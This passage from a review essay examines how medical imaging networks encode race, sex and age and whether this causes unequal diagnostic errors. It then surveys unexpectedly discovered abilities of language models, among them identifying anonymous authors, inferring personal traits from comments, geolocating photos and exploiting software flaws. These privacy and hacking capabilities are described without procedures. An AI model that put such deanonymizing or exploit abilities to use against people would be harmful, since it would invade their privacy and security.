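Here *s* is the list of numbers for one scan, *G* is the generator and *C* is the classifier's score. The term *a*σⱼ*e*ⱼ shifts number *j* alone, by a fixed multiple of its usual spread. If the shift moves the score from 0.40 to 0.60, Δⱼ is 0.20, which exceeds the study's threshold of 0.15. The team kept the numbers whose shifts passed this threshold on the most scans and discarded any that raised the score on some scans and lowered it on others. A panel that included doctors, social scientists and engineers then looked at pairs of redrawn scans and tried to name what had changed.

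Lang and colleagues applied this method to eight prediction tasks. Some results matched medical knowledge, which suggests the method can find real signs. For example, wider retinal veins raised the score for smoking, and narrower arteries raised the score for high blood pressure. Other results exposed confounders. In photographs of the outside of the eye, thicker eyeliner raised the score for low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. Thicker eyeliner also raised the score for female sex, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age.

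When a model predicted sex from retinal photographs, more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the score for male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected a quirk of the dataset, such as a difference in short-sightedness or pigmentation between its men and women.

Three changes affected the score for Black race on chest X-rays:

| Change in the redrawn X-ray | Score for Black race | The panel's possible explanations |
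|---|---|---|
| Bones stand out more | Rises | Bone density, perhaps shaped by environment or living conditions |
| Larger upper lungs | Falls | Differences in lung disease or in screening for it |
| Collarbones higher relative to the lungs | Falls | More bedside X-rays among the White patients in the data |

The panel had expected the opposite collarbone effect, because collarbones appear higher on bedside X-rays and Black patients in the United States are more often in hospital. But in this dataset, White patients made up a relatively larger share of the bedside images. This explanation fits Lotter's evidence that the X-ray view contributes to race prediction.

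The bone result can be reconciled with the experiment in which Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightness of bones and still got accurate predictions. A network may use bone contrast when it is available, and a new network trained without it may rely on other cues.

StylEx has an advantage over a saliency map because it changes the image and measures the effect on the model's output. It can also reveal cues that are spread across the whole image, such as exposure in X-rays. Changing the exposure altered the score for "abnormal", though the paper calls the cue overexposure in one place and underexposure in another. But changing one number in the generator may change several features together, and the panel's names for the changes are interpretations. The experts could see some changes but not describe them. Lang and colleagues present their explanations as hypotheses for later studies and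 make no claim about causes.

### Describing the differences in words

RadDiff describes the differences between groups of X-rays in words instead of pictures. To study race prediction, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 chest X-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients. It was about 75% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. They kept the images for which the classifier predicted race with more than 95% confidence and used RadDiff to compare the groups.

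The list for White patients compared with Asian patients included more implanted drug-delivery ports, more breathing tubes in a particular position and more large hernias. In the reverse comparison, seven of the top ten differences described the Asian patients' scans as normal in some respect.

These descriptions only weakly support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that models recognize race from the way hospitals acquire images. A port or a breathing tube reflects a patient's treatment more than the settings of an X-ray machine, and a hernia is part of the patient's anatomy. RadDiff also works partly from captions by a model that writes radiology reports. Such reports mention tubes, fluid and hernias but rarely mention build or bone contrast, so RadDiff is more likely to find differences in tubes, fluid and hernias. Some entries are also hard to reconcile, such as those for Asian patients,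 which list both more cases of a collapsed lung and more scans without one.

Two groups of images can differ in ways that the classifier doesn't use. Shen and colleagues did not test whether erasing the ports and tubes changed the race scores. Radiologists judged the findings meaningful, which suggests that they are plausible but doesn't show that the classifier relies on them. Disease is also unlikely to be the main cue, since networks predict race well in patients with no sign of disease.

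### Testing the clues on new patients

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) went further than the other teams in checking their explanations. They trained a network to predict sex from retinal photographs and used visualizations of its decisions only to generate hypotheses, 14 in all, about how men's and women's retinas differ.

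They then measured the proposed features on an independent dataset, where nine of the 14 differed significantly between the sexes. They tested those nine on another new dataset, and five of the differences replicated. In men, the network of blood vessels was longer, with more nodes and branches, vessels covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. This last result agrees with the higher green and blue intensities that the hand-measurement study had found in women.

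The repeated test was worthwhile because testing 14 features at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.7 false positives on average even if none of the differences were real. Four of the nine promising features failed the second time, either because they were flukes or because the differences were too small to detect again.

Finally, the team gave 26 ophthalmologists the training described earlier. Their performance rose from chance level by 2.63 standard deviations (*p* < 0.001). This is a very large effect, but it doesn't show how often they were right. If their scores had a standard deviation of five percentage points, for example, the gain would be about 13 points.

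These results show that the features are real, but not that the network relies on them. Researchers could find a real difference in the vessels by studying a network that bases most of its predictions on something else. To test whether the network relies on the vessels, researchers would have to change them in the photographs and measure the effect on the score, as StylEx does with its redrawn scans.

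Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues later used networks and explanation methods to investigate whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women (*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, 2025). They selected 2,967 images so that the two groups matched in age, ethnicity and severity of disease, which makes it harder for a network to tell the groups apart by those factors.

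The same steps could work for race in chest X-rays. The three cues from Lang and colleagues are specific enough to measure at another hospital, among patients who were all X-rayed from the same view. If the difference in collarbone height disappeared there, the X-ray view would probably explain the original difference.

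## Testing whether the encoded attribute affects the diagnosis

A probe can show that a diagnostic network encodes race, sex or age, but not that its diagnoses depend on them. Some researchers have tested for dependence by comparing many networks to see whether those that encode an attribute more strongly also make more unequal errors. Others have removed the attribute from a network's features and measured how much worse the diagnoses became. The comparisons suggest that diagnoses do depend on the encoded attribute, but removing race or sex seems to make them almost no worse.

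### Stronger encoding and larger gaps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic labels, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The labels were "no finding", effusion, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

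The researchers trained a probe to predict the attribute from each network's frozen features and recorded the probe's AUC. They also measured a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the network missed disease, including by wrongly reporting "no finding". The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points in some cases.

Networks with stronger encoding tended to have larger gaps:

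| Label | Attribute | Correlation (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

Each data point in these correlations is a whole network. An *R* of 0.82 means that networks from which a probe reads age more accurately usually have larger gaps. We can't infer from this how erasing age from one network's features would affect that network. A training setting could affect both measurements. For instance, a weak penalty on large weights might let a network retain more detail of every kind, including age, and also copy more of the labeling errors for one group. Age is also closely linked to illness, so a network that gets better at separating sick from healthy patients will make age easier to read even if it never uses age.

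The correlations also use far fewer than 3,456 networks. The reported *p*-values imply about 25 to 35 networks for each correlation, roughly the number that one training method would supply (12 settings times three starts) after the team excluded networks with an AUC below 0.7.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it, yet they write in their summary that they "confirm that medical imaging AI leverages demographic shortcuts". Their experiments with corrective training are better evidence for this claim than the correlations. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the patient's group from the features, and the disease network receives a penalty whenever that classifier succeeds. This closed a gap of about 20 percentage points in missed cardiomegaly between the youngest and oldest groups, with little loss of AUC. However,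 a method that weights patients by group, without directly trying to remove the attribute, also closed the gap. Closing the gap therefore doesn't prove that the encoded attribute had caused it.

### Turning the encoding up and down

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, deliberately varied how strongly a network encoded age. They gave a diagnostic network a second prediction layer, for age, so that errors on both tasks shaped the shared features. They multiplied the age layer's contribution to each weight update by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushed the features to encode age more strongly, and a negative one less strongly. They trained 125 networks for each experiment, using 25 factors with five random starts each.

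They measured how strongly age was encoded by a probe's average error in years, so a larger error means weaker encoding. Their measure of unfairness, separation, describes how quickly the rates of correct detections and false alarms change with the patient's age. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade, because *e*^(0.01 × 10) = 1.105.

The team trained networks to detect effusion on three versions of the chest X-ray collection from the National Institutes of Health. They made the biased version by dropping many older patients without effusion and many younger patients with it, and the balanced version by approximately matching the ages.

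| Training data | How much older patients with effusion were | Rank correlation between probe error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Balanced | About the same age | 0.116, not significant |

The negative values mean that networks with less information about age were fairer. The effect was strong in the biased data, where age helped predict the diagnosis, and absent in the balanced data, where it did not.

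The team also compared networks trained on the two altered datasets, choosing ones that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the biased data.

Brown and colleagues then tested race in networks that detect cardiomegaly on CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (rank correlation 0.469, *p* < 0.001). Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. Because the researchers varied the encoding themselves, this correlation is better evidence than one across independently tuned networks. However, a negative factor can also damage features that help with the diagnosis. In the original effusion data, the networks with weaker age encoding were slightly fairer but less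 accurate.

The team found no clear sign of a shortcut in a skin-disease model. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognizing acne in older people. But the correlation between encoding and unfairness was only −0.177 (*p* = 0.0746). The team concluded that the main cause of the gap was probably something else, such as acne looking different in older patients. However, −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data. Falling on opposite sides of the usual 5% cut-off is a weak basis for treating the two results as different in kind.

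### Removing an attribute from the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to take attributes out of the features altogether. Foundation models are large networks that other developers reuse for their own tasks. The team tested six of them on 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 MIMIC-CXR patients, using 24 attributes and 10 findings. For each combination, they took four steps:

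1. Pass the X-rays through the frozen network and record the features, *X*.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts every feature from the attribute *a*.
3. Subtract the predictions, which leaves *X̃* = *X* − *X̂*(*a*).
4. Train a new linear classifier for the finding on *X̃*, and compare its AUC with that of a classifier trained on *X*.

The result is a measure they call dependence:

dependence = AUC(*X*) − AUC(*X̃*)

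For a yes-or-no attribute, the subtraction removes nearly all of the difference between the two groups' averages, so a feature that averages 0.3 in men and 0.1 in women has almost the same average in both groups afterwards. If the classifier depends on that difference, its diagnostic AUC should fall.

| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Diagnostic AUC lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|
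| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The probes detected sex and race more accurately than heart failure, but removing the information about heart failure worsened the diagnoses 12 times as much as removing the information about race. Kim and colleagues explain this by how strongly each attribute is associated with the findings. They measure this association by the odds ratio, the odds of a finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among the rest. The absolute value of its logarithm accounted for 50.6% of the variation in how much the diagnoses depended on each attribute. Heart failure often causes fluid in the chest and an enlarged heart, so it helps predict several of the labels.

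Race does not fit this explanation neatly. Its average association with the findings was about as strong as age's (0.24 for race and 0.23 for age on the logarithmic scale), but removing age lowered performance by 0.012, eight times as much as removing race. The team attributes the difference to other illnesses, which account for much of race's association with the findings, and to the concentration of that association in a few findings.

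The procedure removes only information that a linear model can use. Afterwards, a small neural network could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91 and sex with 0.97. The linear disease classifiers in the study could not use this leftover information, but a network that trains all its layers on disease labels might. The team therefore repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear removal method. Sex and race still had the smallest effect, about one fifth that of heart failure.

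The classifier retrained in step 4 can make up for the missing information with other features, just as a network trained on altered images can switch to other cues. The formula therefore measures how much a diagnosis needs information about race, but the original classifier may have used that information without needing it.

### Equal AUCs and unequal errors

The AUC itself can also hide an effect. Suppose that a network's scores, before it squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 2. In group B, everyone scores half a point lower, so the averages are −0.5 and 1.5. The network reports disease whenever the score exceeds 1:

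| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC within the group | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sick patients it misses | 16% | 31% |
| Healthy patients it wrongly reports as sick | 16% | 7% |

The half-point shift leaves the ranking within group B unchanged, so the AUC stays the same. But at the shared threshold, the network misses almost twice as much disease in group B. Lowering the threshold for group B to 0.5 would give it the same error rates as group A. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) relies on the same property when it adds a fixed offset to each sex's scores, which leaves the AUC within each sex unchanged.

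The removal formula would barely detect this shift. If the groups are equally large and equally ill, the AUC for all patients together is 0.915 with the shift and 0.921 without it. The measured dependence would be −0.006, even though the shift nearly doubled the misses in group B. A value near zero therefore shows that race adds little to the overall ranking of patients, but race may still affect their diagnoses.

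Such shifts would explain why Lotfinia and colleagues found unequal false-alarm rates between racial groups but no significant differences in AUC. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in Boston, and 6 per 100 at Stanford. A shift in scores, as in the example, produces both fewer false alarms and more missed findings. In 60 of the 117 models in Boston, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the most missed findings, compared with about 29 expected if the two rates were unrelated.

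Features from a network with random weights gave a median racial difference in false alarms of 0.093 within hospitals, compared with 0.092 for the public networks, so the gap did not come from anything the image networks had learned. Differences in X-ray view and age did not fully explain it either, because it remained significant in 88 models when the team held view, age and hospital constant.

A shared threshold explains how a shift in scores leads to unequal errors, but not why the scores shifted. The toy effusion network with a score of 1.8*e* + 0.2*r* would produce such a shift by using race. Milder disease in one group, or more bedside X-rays in another, could produce one without using race. Lotter reduced the gap in missed disease by setting separate thresholds for each view, which fits the latter explanation. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any threshold correction, and they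 caution that a difference may exist even if it isn't statistically significant. In Boston, their typical test could detect a racial difference in AUC only if it exceeded about 0.08.

### Balancing the test patients

If a network is more likely to classify young patients as healthy, it will miss more disease in any group that is younger on average. In CheXpert, the Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than the White and Asian patients. To see how much such differences matter, Glocker and colleagues compared the same networks' errors on their original and balanced test sets, using one threshold for all patients.

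| Type of missed disease | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called "no finding", CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Balanced | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sick patients called "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Balanced | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Missed effusions, CheXpert | Original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| | Balanced | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Missed effusions, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
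| | Balanced | 15% | 18% | 20% |

For "no finding", balancing removed the gap on CheXpert and most of it on MIMIC-CXR. This suggests that much of the underdiagnosis Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported came from differences in age and disease between the groups. The gap in missed effusions hardly changed. On CheXpert, the AUC for effusion after balancing was also lower for Black patients (0.85) than for White (0.87) and Asian patients (0.88), so changing the threshold alone would not fix the problem.

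The team also tested each network on scans from the other hospital. On MIMIC-CXR scans, the network trained on CheXpert called 25% of sick Black patients healthy. The network trained on MIMIC-CXR did so equally often, even though Black patients supplied 18% of its training scans and only 7% of the CheXpert network's. A bias peculiar to one training set would probably not have produced such similar errors. However, software extracted the disease labels in both datasets from radiology reports, so the networks could have learned the same labeling errors.

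A gap that disappears after balancing can still harm patients. Black patients at Stanford are younger than the others, and the network still misses their disease more often. The balanced test shows only that age and illness are more likely causes than race. Sutariya and Petersen conclude from this and later work that disease networks learn racial shortcuts only slightly, if at all. They also note that researchers found larger racial differences in the features of a foundation model than in those of a network trained on one disease.

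### How far the findings can be reconciled

The studies disagree most visibly about age. Kim and colleagues removed age together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The diagnostic AUC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between age groups did not shrink. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed the linear traces of sex, race and age from two foundation models' features on CheXpert, and the gaps between age groups did shrink. They compared how often the resulting classifiers called sick patients healthy:

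| Gap in missed disease | Foundation model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 compared with 60 to 80 | BiomedCLIP | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| Under 40 compared with 60 to 80 | RAD-DINO | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Black compared with White | BiomedCLIP | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| Black compared with White | RAD-DINO | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The choice of measure probably explains much of the conflict. Kim and colleagues compared AUCs within each age group, which stay the same when all of a group's scores shift up or down together. Askari and Golnari compared errors at a shared threshold, which change with such a shift. They also used small neural networks instead of linear classifiers, and data from a different hospital.

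For race, their results are inconclusive. One model's gap fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but the confidence interval for that drop includes zero, and the other model's gap barely changed. The removal was also incomplete, since a flexible probe still predicted sex from RAD-DINO's features with an AUC of 0.994.

Kim and colleagues also found that removing race left the racial gap in AUC almost unchanged, at 0.070 instead of 0.071. Part of that gap may have been sampling noise, which removing race cannot reduce. The difference between the best and worst of four groups is above zero even if a model works equally well for all of them, because chance affects small groups more. On the same hospital's data, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median racial difference in AUC of 0.060 and calculated that chance alone would produce 0.046. Kim and colleagues found larger gaps at the threshold, up to 0.17 for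 false alarms, but they tracked only the AUC gaps in their removal experiments.

The evidence that disease models use age is strong. For race, the cardiomegaly experiment suggests that models use it, but the removal results show that it adds very little to accuracy, and the balanced test sets show that some of the unequal errors have other causes. These findings are compatible if race slightly shifts some networks' scores without making them much more accurate. The size of the effect would then depend on the disease and the training data.

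A more direct test would change a patient's race in the image, keep everything else the same and see whether the diagnosis changes. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes such a test, which uses an image generator to alter the scans. The test is weak because the generator's representation of race comes from the same data. If White patients in those data have more bedside X-rays, the generator may also change the apparent view, and an effect of the view would be mistaken for an effect of race.

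### What attempts to remove the information achieved

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried to keep networks from learning demographic attributes by distorting the training images. They rotated the X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them and warped them as a fisheye lens would. They then trained separate networks to predict the attributes and to detect 10 findings. In the table, the AUCs for race and age are averages over the groups, and the disparity is the difference in diagnostic error rates between groups:

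| Attribute | AUC for predicting it, ordinary images | AUC, distorted images | Disparity, ordinary images | Disparity, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Age | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.027 | 0.021 |

The disparities fell by 5.45% for race, 13.94% for age and 22.22% for sex, while the average AUC for the findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724. The distortions made race much harder to predict, but the racial disparity barely changed, and its confidence intervals before and after overlap almost completely (0.010 to 0.100 and 0.007 to 0.097). The disparity between the sexes fell most in relative terms, although the networks could still predict sex almost perfectly. If hiding the attribute had made the diagnoses fairer, the racial disparity should have fallen more than the disparity between the sexes.

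Another of their experiments raises the same doubt. They averaged the original network's predictions over 12 distorted copies of each test image. This reduced the racial disparity to 0.047, lower than with retraining, without changing what the network had learned. Some other disparities grew. For example, retraining on distorted images raised the difference in AUC between age groups from 0.114 to 0.125. Wang and colleagues also compared their method with several others, including adversarial training, and found that none was consistently best.

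Reducing the gap between groups in one kind of error can widen the gap in another. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia detector that gave women more false alarms than men. Balanced sampling and adversarial training reduced this difference, but at the same fixed threshold they widened the gap in detected pneumonia, because detection improved more for men.

Corrections can also fail when a network moves to another hospital. Yang and colleagues tested their MIMIC-CXR networks on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with higher AUCs in Boston generally had higher AUCs elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. In five of 16 combinations of label and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. In a separate test, a network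 trained at Stanford misclassified sick men and women as healthy at about the same rate on Stanford data. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

The team then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a network for use elsewhere. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, networks whose features revealed the least about the attribute had smaller fairness gaps on average than networks chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital. Adversarial training also did better at new hospitals than the other training methods. Encoding may therefore be a useful warning sign even where it doesn't cause the unequal errors, since networks that retain less demographic detail may also retain fewer other details specific to the original hospital.

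## How unexpected capabilities of general-purpose models came to light

Anyone with an account can try out a language model without a probe and discover something new that it can do. Some of the cases below began with a user experimenting in the first days after a release, and others with researchers who had a specific suspicion or with a developer's own tests. It is usually easy to find out who noticed a capability first and much harder to show that the developer had not aimed for it.

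### One added sentence

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already selling. Other researchers had recently shown that large models do better on multi-step problems when the prompt contains several worked examples. Kojima and colleagues left out the examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". The model then wrote out its reasoning, and they included that reasoning in a second prompt to get the final answer.

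They extracted the final answers in two ways, either with wording adapted to the type of question or with the general phrase "The answer is". The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Plain, adapted wording | Step by step, adapted wording | Plain, general wording | Step by step, general wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (harder arithmetic) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
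| Coin Flip (tracking a coin) | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |

The gains in arithmetic are large with either wording, but the apparent gain on StrategyQA is not real. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives about 50%, so the plain prompt's score of 12.7% probably means that the scoring program did not accept the format of most answers. With the general wording, the plain prompt did slightly better than the step-by-step one.

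The model's weights did not change, so it already had the ability to solve most MultiArith problems before anyone typed the sentence. Specialists had not expected this. Multi-step problems had been hard even for models with more than 100 billion weights, and the earlier work on worked examples did not report how models performed without them. Their surprise is little evidence of what OpenAI had been aiming for, since the company had trained this model to follow instructions. But the same sentence raised the MultiArith score of Google's PaLM from 25.5% to 66.1%, so a peculiarity of OpenAI's training is an unlikely explanation.

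### Personal traits in ordinary comments

Until 2023, research on privacy and language models dealt mostly with memorization, where a model repeats personal data from its training text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, suspected that models could also infer facts about a writer from text they had not been trained on. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

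The team collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and read them to infer eight attributes of the users, including age, income, location and place of birth. They recorded 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The model had only the text of the comments, while the human readers could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from.

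Human readers inferred these labels and the Reddit users never confirmed them, so the score measures agreement between GPT-4 and careful human readers. It also covers only the labels those readers could infer, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 users and eight attributes. GPT-4 may do much worse on the rest.

After commercial anonymizing software removed every place name it detected, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%, because slang and references to local customs remained in the text.

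The study appeared about seven months after GPT-4's release, and the team informed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing it. The companies' models seldom refused the requests. Google's refused most often, 10.7% of the time, and many of those refusals were for comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence. Safety training had evidently not prepared the models for such requests, which suggests that the developers had given this use little thought. Other researchers had already mentioned the risk, though, so the capability was not a complete surprise.

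### Naming the author of a text

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper explains that whenever a company releases a new model, she pastes in some of her unpublished drafts and asks who wrote them. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026), named Piper from 125 words about a Ukrainian television series. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

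Piper had turned off the features that give the model information about the user. She got the same answer through the programming interface, and a friend got it on his own computer. Information about the user can affect the answer. One of her readers at first got other writers' names, then realized that most of them came from a list of favourite authors in the reader's account settings. After deleting the list, the reader repeatedly got Piper's name.

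The model could not identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, but some of its wrong guesses were people in the same social circle. She thought its explanations were often nonsense. For the film review, for example, it claimed that effective altruists, whose movement Piper has written about, famously love the film.

Stevens, who calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet, had repeated the experiment by April 18 and described it in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). Claude gave no information when he asked directly what it knew about him, but it reliably named him from his writing. The columnist Megan McArdle tested Claude on an unpublished science-fiction novel, and FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes her report that it needed 1,132 words to identify the author.

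People who get a striking result are more likely to write about it, so such reports cannot show how often the method works. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, using the 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had permission to study the reviews. Nobody had ever published the reviews or their authors' names, so no model could have memorized the answers. With no web access and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%.

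Opus 5.5 can identify writers partly by their style, but much of this skill consists of knowing who works on what. In a test on 34 new research papers, the model first received five keywords about each paper and had to name two people who work on the topic. For 12% of the papers, one of the two was an author. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When the model received the full text and had to name the author, it was 76%.

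Accuracy also rises with the amount a person has written online. Fable 5.2 identified 2% of new comments by Reddit users who had not posted in the same forum during the past year, and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts there. This is consistent with the ability being a by-product of learning to predict internet text, which often includes the author's name. But a model deliberately trained to name authors would also do best on those it had read most. The better evidence for a by-product is that models from three competing companies can identify authors, although doing so has little obvious commercial value.

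Researchers had come close to this finding before Piper. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen and Carlini, February 2026) showed that a model with internet access could match pseudonymous accounts to real people, a job that would take a human investigator hours. Piper's test required no searching.

### Photographs and old ciphers

OpenAI announced two models that can reason about images, o3 and o4-mini, on April 16, 2025. By the next day, users were posting examples in which o3 worked out where someone had taken a photograph. TechSpot reported that they gave it restaurant menus and selfies and told it to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street images. The model could crop, rotate and enlarge a picture while working on it.

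Willison (2025) describes a match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player. The model won narrowly over five rounds. Patterson was closer in three of them, but o3 gained more points in the other two. He also put false GPS coordinates into the image files, and o3 rejected them because they pointed to suburban Bangkok and the scenery looked Andean. Five rounds are too few to rank the two players, but o3's rejection of the false coordinates shows that it was not just reading the location from the file.

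PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) presents ChatGPT's ability to guess where a photo was taken as something users discovered. The evidence that OpenAI had not expected this ability is weak. According to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, an example in OpenAI's own announcement seems to have started the craze. *ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025) says the ability existed for a while before o3 made it popular.

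Historical ciphers are a somewhat better example. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the news agency AFP in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. The Straits Times published the interview as *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer who needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking, took six hours to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that he gave the model only a blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal, so it had to transcribe the symbols as well as break the code.

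A proposed solution is easy to check if the message is long, because a wrong key almost never produces readable text. For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are 26! possible keys, and specifying one takes about 88 bits. Ordinary English carries roughly 3.2 bits per letter less than random letters do, so the message needs about

88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

before only one key is likely to make sense. Ciphers with more symbols need longer messages. Church's letter ran to two dozen lines, and he asked Tomokiyo to verify the result. Other solutions are less secure. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and a reader replied with a link to a purported refutation. That cipher is only two lines long.

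Researchers had been building specialized AI systems to break ciphers, but dozens of solutions came from general models once the public could use them. The companies that built these models probably did not pursue codebreaking as a goal in itself. Schneier sees it as an example of the models' broader skill at searching through many possibilities and testing each one.

### Hacking ability that the developer reported first

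Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations because of what the company had seen it do. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it a general-purpose language model and recounts the main result, which was that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

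Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each. For exploitation, the research group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

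The evidence on finding flaws is ambiguous. In May 2026, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than in an average period of 2025. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and people who search more will find more, even with an older model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is heavily audited software, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it.

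What a developer discovers also depends on when it tests. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at these tasks as GPT-5.5, and further training produced the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. A developer that tested only the early version would have missed most of the improvement.

Better hacking was foreseeable, since writing an exploit is mostly programming, a skill that AI companies deliberately improve. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, also points out that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had made a marked jump in hacking ability in February 2026. At most, the size of the next jump was unexpected.

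### Old abilities and new ones

Some of these capabilities had been waiting in a released model, and others arrived with a new one:

| Capability | Who found it | When | Did earlier models have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step arithmetic | Outside researchers | Less than a year after release | The same model had it all along |
| Inferring personal traits | Outside researchers | About seven months after release | Smaller models had it to a lesser degree |
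| Naming authors | A user | Within two days | Disputed |
| Locating photographs | Users | Within about a day | Yes, less well |
| Solving old ciphers | Users | While the models were the newest available | Unknown |
| Exploiting software flaws | The developer | Before release | Yes, but much less well |

None of these discoveries started with an incident in which something went wrong. The medical discovery came closest, because unequal errors in X-ray programs had prompted the question about race.

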